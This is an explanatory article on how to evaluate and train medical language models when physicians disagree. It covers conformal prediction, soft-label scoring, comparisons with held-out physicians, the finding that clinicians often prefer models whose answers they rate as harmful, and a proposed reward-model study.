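In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of calibrating on voted labels in 1,949 skin cases, with a coverage target of 73%. The prediction sets met the target for the voted labels, but on average covered only 62% of the dermatologists' combined distribution.

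To correct this, the researchers drew ten labels for each calibration case from the dermatologists' distribution and used all of them to choose the threshold. For the growth, about three of the ten labels would be hemangioma and three melanoma. Average coverage rose to the 73% target, while the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this result. With several labels per case, the proof allows twice the intended rate of misses, so a 73% target guarantees only 46% coverage. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another way to build the sets that restores the full guarantee. With either method, coverage is an average over patients and can be much lower for a particular patient. Coverage also measures agreement with dermatologists' opinions, which a biopsy could prove wrong.

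A patient can't do much with a list of four or five conditions, so the model should explain which of them affect the next step. In this case, melanoma is a reason to arrange an examination even though hemangioma is more likely.

### Ask for the split instead of counting answers

To estimate how physicians would split on a question, a developer can ask a language model to state what share of people would choose each answer. Asking the model the same question ten times and counting its answers works poorly if the answers hardly vary, as ValuePrism found on medical dilemmas.

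*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated shares with counts of repeated answers in 120 settings, using models of several sizes on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Stated shares were closer to people's actual split in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items that strongly divided people. But counting repeated answers was usually better at predicting the majority's choice, so a developer who tests only whether a model matches the majority could choose the worse method for detecting disagreement.

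Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse on the divisive items than comparable models without that training, beating them in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that those from the reasoning models were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the labeling instructions in the same way. Step-by-step reasoning helped the other models, so the poor results may be due more to the training than to the reasoning itself.

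Models' estimates of how many physicians hold each view are still too unreliable to quote to patients. On randomly chosen pairs of chatbot answers, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23, and none of the data were medical. A model should tell a parent that seven in ten doctors would wait only if that number comes from a survey of doctors.

### False balance, hedging and the burden on patients

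Presenting two options can make a fringe view look as well supported as the standard one. Sorensen and colleagues call this false balance and suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, though they note that this is difficult for language models. The developer can also leave out any plan that few physicians would accept from a colleague. The model should describe physicians' support for a plan and the evidence for it in separate sentences, because a plan can be popular without good trials behind it.

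A model that mentioned every split vote in ClinAlign would hedge on nearly half of its answers, and patients would soon learn to skip the caveats, including the important ones. Many of those splits were probably mistakes or close calls between similar answers. The model should mention a disagreement only if it remains after the physicians have the same facts and the choice makes a difference to the patient.

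Training on votes can make a model too assertive. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers, so raters may mark down an answer for admitting real uncertainty. A rubric can counter this by crediting answers that name the disputed choice and explain what would favor each side. It should give no credit for general phrases such as "every patient is different".

Some patients don't want to choose. A parent who has been awake all night with a crying child may only want to know what to do. The model can give a default recommendation first, then explain the alternative in a sentence or two. Many people will follow whatever comes first, so the default should be a plan that nearly all physicians accept, and the model should explain when a different choice makes sense.

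### A good and a bad answer

The parent has now added that no fluid is draining from her three-year-old's ear and that she can easily see a doctor again. A bad answer might read:

> Some doctors recommend starting antibiotics for an ear infection right away, while others prefer to wait. Both approaches have benefits and risks, and the best choice depends on the child, so I recommend deciding with a healthcare professional.

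Every sentence is true, but the parent still doesn't know what to do tonight. The answer makes the two plans look equally popular and doesn't name a single benefit or risk. A better one would be:

> She probably doesn't need an antibiotic today. Most doctors would treat the pain and wait two days, because earaches like this often clear up on their own. Some would start an antibiotic now, which can shorten the pain for some children but can also cause diarrhea or a rash. If another painful night worries you more than those side effects, you could ask her doctor about starting today. Either way, she should have a children's pain reliever at the dose for her weight. She should see a doctor in two days if she isn't better, or today if fluid drains from the ear, her fever reaches 39 °C, or the pain becomes severe. She needs urgent help if the area behind her ear swells, or if she becomes unusually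 drowsy or stops drinking.

The second answer gives the majority's plan as a default and explains why a parent might choose the other plan. It uses the phrase "most doctors" because a survey of 20 physicians doesn't support anything more precise. If the parent had written that she couldn't get back to a doctor within two days, the answer should have begun with advice to see one today about an antibiotic, which four of the five physicians on the original panel chose for a family in that position.

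## Testing a model when the physicians do not agree

Most tests of medical models measure accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches a single reference label. Suppose six of ten physicians would wait before treating an earache and four would start antibiotics. If the label is the majority vote, a model that recommends antibiotics gets no credit, the same score it would get for recommending a tenfold overdose of ibuprofen. Accuracy also gives full credit to a model that assigns 95% probability to waiting, even though only 60% of the physicians would wait.

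### Scoring predictions against the votes

If a model gives a probability for each option, a developer can compare it with the vote split. A chatbot that only writes answers has to be asked what share of physicians would choose each option. Let $q$ be the share who chose to wait and $p$ the share the model predicted. The log score is the soft-label training loss, applied to votes the model hasn't seen:

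$$S = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Lower is better. The Kullback-Leibler divergence subtracts the score of the best possible prediction, $p = q$, so a perfect model gets 0:

$$D = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Here is how three models would do on the 6–4 earache question:

| Predicted share for waiting | Accuracy | Log score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Correct | 0.67 | 0 |
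| 45% | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 95% | Correct | 1.23 | 0.56 |

The model that predicted 45% comes close to the physicians' actual split, but it is the only one that accuracy counts as wrong.

Like squared error, divergence is biased when panels are small. If 60% of all physicians would wait, a model that predicts 60% still has an average divergence of 0.21 from panels of three. The log score doesn't have this bias and gives the same difference between two models, so it is the safer measure to report.

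Calibration checks whether predictions are right on average. The developer sorts the pairs into groups with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction, $\bar p_b$, with the average share of votes, $\bar q_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar p_b - \bar q_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of pairs. If a model predicts about 80% on 200 pairs and physicians chose the predicted answer in 65% of votes, the model is overconfident by 15 points. Three votes per pair are enough to measure this gap, since chance differences between panels largely cancel out within a large group. But a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated and useless when the answer order within each pair is shuffled, so calibration should be reported with the log score.

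The developer should also report results on agreed and contested questions separately. A model that always predicts 50% gets a log score of 0.69 on every question. The best possible score is 0.67 when physicians split 60–40, 0.33 when they split 90–10 and 0 when they are unanimous. Contested questions can therefore expose an overconfident model, but they hardly distinguish a knowledgeable model from one that always predicts 50%, so the developer needs the agreed questions for that comparison.

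### When the ranking of models changes

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* shows how much this separation can matter. It uses 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, with reference labels from five radiologists. Three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models then read the same images. These are the accuracies for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

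| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

On the most contested images, the model looks almost as good as a radiologist. On the unanimous ones, it is 26 points behind.

The ranking of models also changes with physician agreement. Gemini 2.5 outperformed the newer Gemini 3.0 on images where physicians split 3–2, but Gemini 3.0 did better on unanimous images. A developer who tested only on contested cases could have kept the weaker model.

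Splitting the results leaves fewer images in each group, which makes the scores less reliable. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3.0 and the radiologists had almost the same F1 score overall (0.66 and 0.68), but on unanimous images the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so a few readings could have produced much of the gap. The result for support devices is more reliable.

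The paper argues that contested questions leave little room for a model to show skill, even with soft labels. They do, but scoring a model against the physicians' split still has some use, because the log score clearly separates a prediction of 60% from one of 95%.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, instead adapt AUC to vote splits. In their soft version, an image that three of five experts called positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative:

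$$\text{soft AUC} = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\sum_{j \text{ ranked above } i} p_j\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of experts who called image $i$ positive, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the totals of the positive and negative shares. The highest possible score is usually below 1. For example, if nine in ten experts call each image in one half of a large set positive, and one in ten call each image in the other half positive, a perfect ranking scores about 0.90.

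The researchers compared four image models on nine tasks, three with skin lesions and six with chest X-rays. Switching to soft measures changed which model ranked first on several tasks. For collapsed lung in one X-ray collection, the ordinary AUCs explained less than half of the variation in the soft AUCs ($R^2$ of 0.465), though that figure comes from only four models. In a separate test of methods for finding mislabeled images, one method fell from second place to near the bottom, while the top method stayed first.

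Rankings based on soft measures were also more consistent when the researchers resampled the annotations. This means they depend less on who labeled the images, but it doesn't show that they identify the better model for patients. Students labeled the skin lesions, so those three tasks provide little evidence about disagreement among experts. Soft AUC also measures only the order of a model's predictions. A model that predicts 95% for an image on which annotators split 6–4 and 99% for a unanimous one can rank them perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

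Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, start from Dawid and Skene's estimates of each rater's errors. They then give each answer partial credit:

$$\text{credit} = \sum_c \gamma_c\, v(c)$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the estimated probability that the answer's true quality is at level $c$, and $v(c)$ is the credit for that level. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being incorrect, 30% of being partly correct and 50% of being correct. With credits of 0, 0.5 and 1, its score is 0.65.

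The researchers tested whether the rankings changed when they left out some raters. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions with 65 raters, a model's rank varied less with partial credit than with majority votes (an average standard deviation of 0.20 places, compared with 0.26). But both methods ranked the six models in the same order when all the raters were included.

On the one medical dataset, five of six systems changed rank and the top two swapped places. These changes are weak evidence for the new method, because the dataset had only two raters and 39 summaries of medical evidence, with four to eight summaries per system, and majority votes gave steadier rankings there (0.50 compared with 0.59). The new method also assumes that each answer has a true quality level, so it can discount a physician from a minority school of thought in grading, as Dawid and Skene's method does in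 training.

### Comparing the model with a held-out physician

An accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how a physician who did not help set the reference labels would score on the same questions. In a further analysis of about 200,000 mammogram screenings, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* had no such physician to compare with the AI, so it simulated one by drawing from the votes used to set the labels. This simulated physician always scores 100% on unanimous cases, because every vote it can draw matches the label.

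Rian Dolphin and Laura Knowles avoided this with a leave-one-out comparison in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses for a case. The researchers set one dermatologist's list aside and combined the other two into a reference. They compared the held-out list with this reference, then did the same with the model's list, cut to the same length. Repeating this for each dermatologist in 78 cases gave 234 comparisons.

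The table shows how often each list met four conditions when the models saw only the photographs.

| Condition | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis appears on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| Top diagnosis appears on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis appears on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
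| Top diagnosis matches the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash matched the dermatologists on the two strictest conditions and trailed them on the others. Its equal performance on those two is less impressive than it sounds, because the dermatologists met them less than a third of the time, and nobody can match both of two colleagues who have no diagnosis in common.

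The differences are also uncertain. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the 234 comparisons come from only 78 cases, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance. The researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist wrote which diagnosis, and the cases where this worked were harder than average. They also counted a diagnosis as wrong if they couldn't match it to the dataset's categories, which they estimate lowered Claude's score by about five points on the last condition.

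Leave-one-out also works for preference pairs, but a model can score higher than physicians without knowing more medicine. If physicians split 60–40 on a pair, two randomly chosen physicians agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random physician 60% of the time. So the developer should not call a model "better than physicians" just because it agrees with them more often than they agree with one another.

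Dolphin and Knowles also checked the models' stated confidence on a larger set of 318 cases. When Gemini rated its confidence in a diagnosis five out of five, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. A rating of five doesn't have to mean 100%, so these numbers alone don't prove overconfidence. More worryingly, the models' confidence in their top diagnosis barely changed between cases and correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' own confidence (0.05 to 0.18), so a clinic couldn't rely on it to decide which patients need a second opinion.

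### Preferred answers can still be harmful

All of these methods test how well a model predicts or matches physicians' judgments, so they can't show whether physicians were judging the right thing. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined that question using 26,804 blinded comparisons that more than 736 clinicians made on the MOOVE platform. The clinicians chose the better of two answers from a pool of 13 language models and also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 counted as a failure.

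The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and on accuracy in 18.4%. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed on harmlessness in 7.2% and on accuracy in 5.1%. Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred, failed on harmlessness in only 6.8%.

These rates can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the models answered different questions and some got more of the difficult image-based ones. Across the 12 models in the paper's results table, a model's preference rank was almost unrelated to how often clinicians found its answers harmful, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. A figure in the paper gives the correlation as −0.64, which doesn't match the table.

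A second analysis avoids the problem of different questions by using 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician rated both answers. Clinicians rarely preferred an answer they considered less safe. The preferred answer had a lower harmlessness rating than the rejected one in 4.0% of comparisons and a lower accuracy rating in 2.1%.

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize a larger number, the 46.0% of comparisons in which the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness. Most of these were ties, though, and if both answers are safe, a clinician has to choose on other grounds. They also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted preferences slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.588 versus 0.551). But the two sets overlap heavily, since together they reached only 0.731. A "complete" answer may also be safer, for example because it mentions the symptoms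 that need urgent care.

Clinicians rarely prefer the less safe answer, yet they prefer models that often fail. The difference in questions may explain part of this, but a preference vote also only compares answers with each other. On questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. If failures were independent, both answers would fail in about 81% of pairs, and one would still win the vote.

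Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing votes in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, which changed the order of the models. But if both answers are dangerous, a dangerous answer still wins after the vote is reversed.

Preserving disagreement doesn't correct errors that every physician misses, either. If eight of ten physicians prefer a detailed answer and none of the ten notices that it gives the wrong dose, a model that predicts an 80% preference for that answer gets the best possible log score.

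A medical model therefore needs a separate safety check, in which physicians examine each answer on its own for harm. The developer should set a maximum failure rate in advance, and a high preference score shouldn't make up for exceeding it. One physician's warning should go to an adjudication panel instead of being outvoted, because the other physicians may have missed the danger. If physicians find no harmful answers in a random sample of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. The developer needs a separate sample for each high-risk specialty, since a low average failure rate could hide a high one like that for electrocardiograms.

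### The comparison nobody seems to have run

A limited literature search turned up no study that compares majority labels, soft labels, annotator-specific heads and distributional reward models on physicians' preferences between language-model answers. The evidence for choosing among them comes from other kinds of data:

| Comparison | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels or majority labels | Prostate tissue images (Mittmann and colleagues) | Soft labels much better in one setup, about equal in others |
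| Separate heads or averaged grades | Photographs of the retina (Guan and colleagues) | Separate heads better |
| Separate heads or majority labels | Social media posts (Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues) | Separate heads slightly better |
| Distributional or Bradley-Terry reward models | General chat data (*Diverging Preferences*) | Similar accuracy after changes to the loss, somewhat better at finding disagreement |

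Fang and colleagues made the closest direct comparison, testing Bradley-Terry models, including one trained on majority labels, against mean-and-variance models on four general datasets, but they didn't include separate heads. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues trained groups of reward models on vote shares, but in one of their datasets the "voters" were reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports experiments in which soft labels were hard to use effectively in the Bradley-Terry loss, so they may not help.

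*MedGUIDE* (2025) trained a reward model with five heads on medical experts' ratings, but each head predicts one quality criterion rather than a particular physician's ratings. The experts also gave each question a single score per criterion, so the data contained no disagreement for the model to learn from.

To fill the gap, researchers could have 30 physicians each rank four answers to each of 100 questions. With five physicians per question, this would cover 600 questions and give 18,000 pairwise votes. Having four answers per question would also let researchers estimate the spread of each answer's scores. At ten minutes per ranking, the physicians would need about 500 hours in total.

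The researchers would train all four kinds of reward model on these votes, starting from the same language model and repeating each run several times. Two controls would help explain any differences:

- A majority-label model with all its scores divided by one constant, chosen on separate votes. If this does as well as soft labels, the main benefit of soft labels is less overconfidence, which is easy to fix afterward.
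- A model with separate heads but shuffled physician names, to test whether the heads learn anything about individual physicians.

For the main test, 25 new physicians would each judge the same 200 new pairs, then judge 50 of them again a few weeks later to measure occasion noise. The researchers would compare log scores on agreed and contested pairs. They would also keep some of the original 30 physicians' rankings out of training and test on those, because separate heads are most likely to help with physicians whose other rankings were used to train the model.

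Another useful test would compare two ways of dividing the same 3,000 rankings: five for each of 600 questions, or one for each of 3,000 questions. Collecting several rankings per question may reveal more about disagreement, but the model may learn less medicine from the smaller set of questions.

Finally, the researchers would use each reward model to train a language model. Physicians would then judge whether the answers are acceptable and whether any could cause harm, without knowing which method produced which answer. A reward model that predicts votes better may not lead to better advice, so only this step would show whether the extra effort helps patients.
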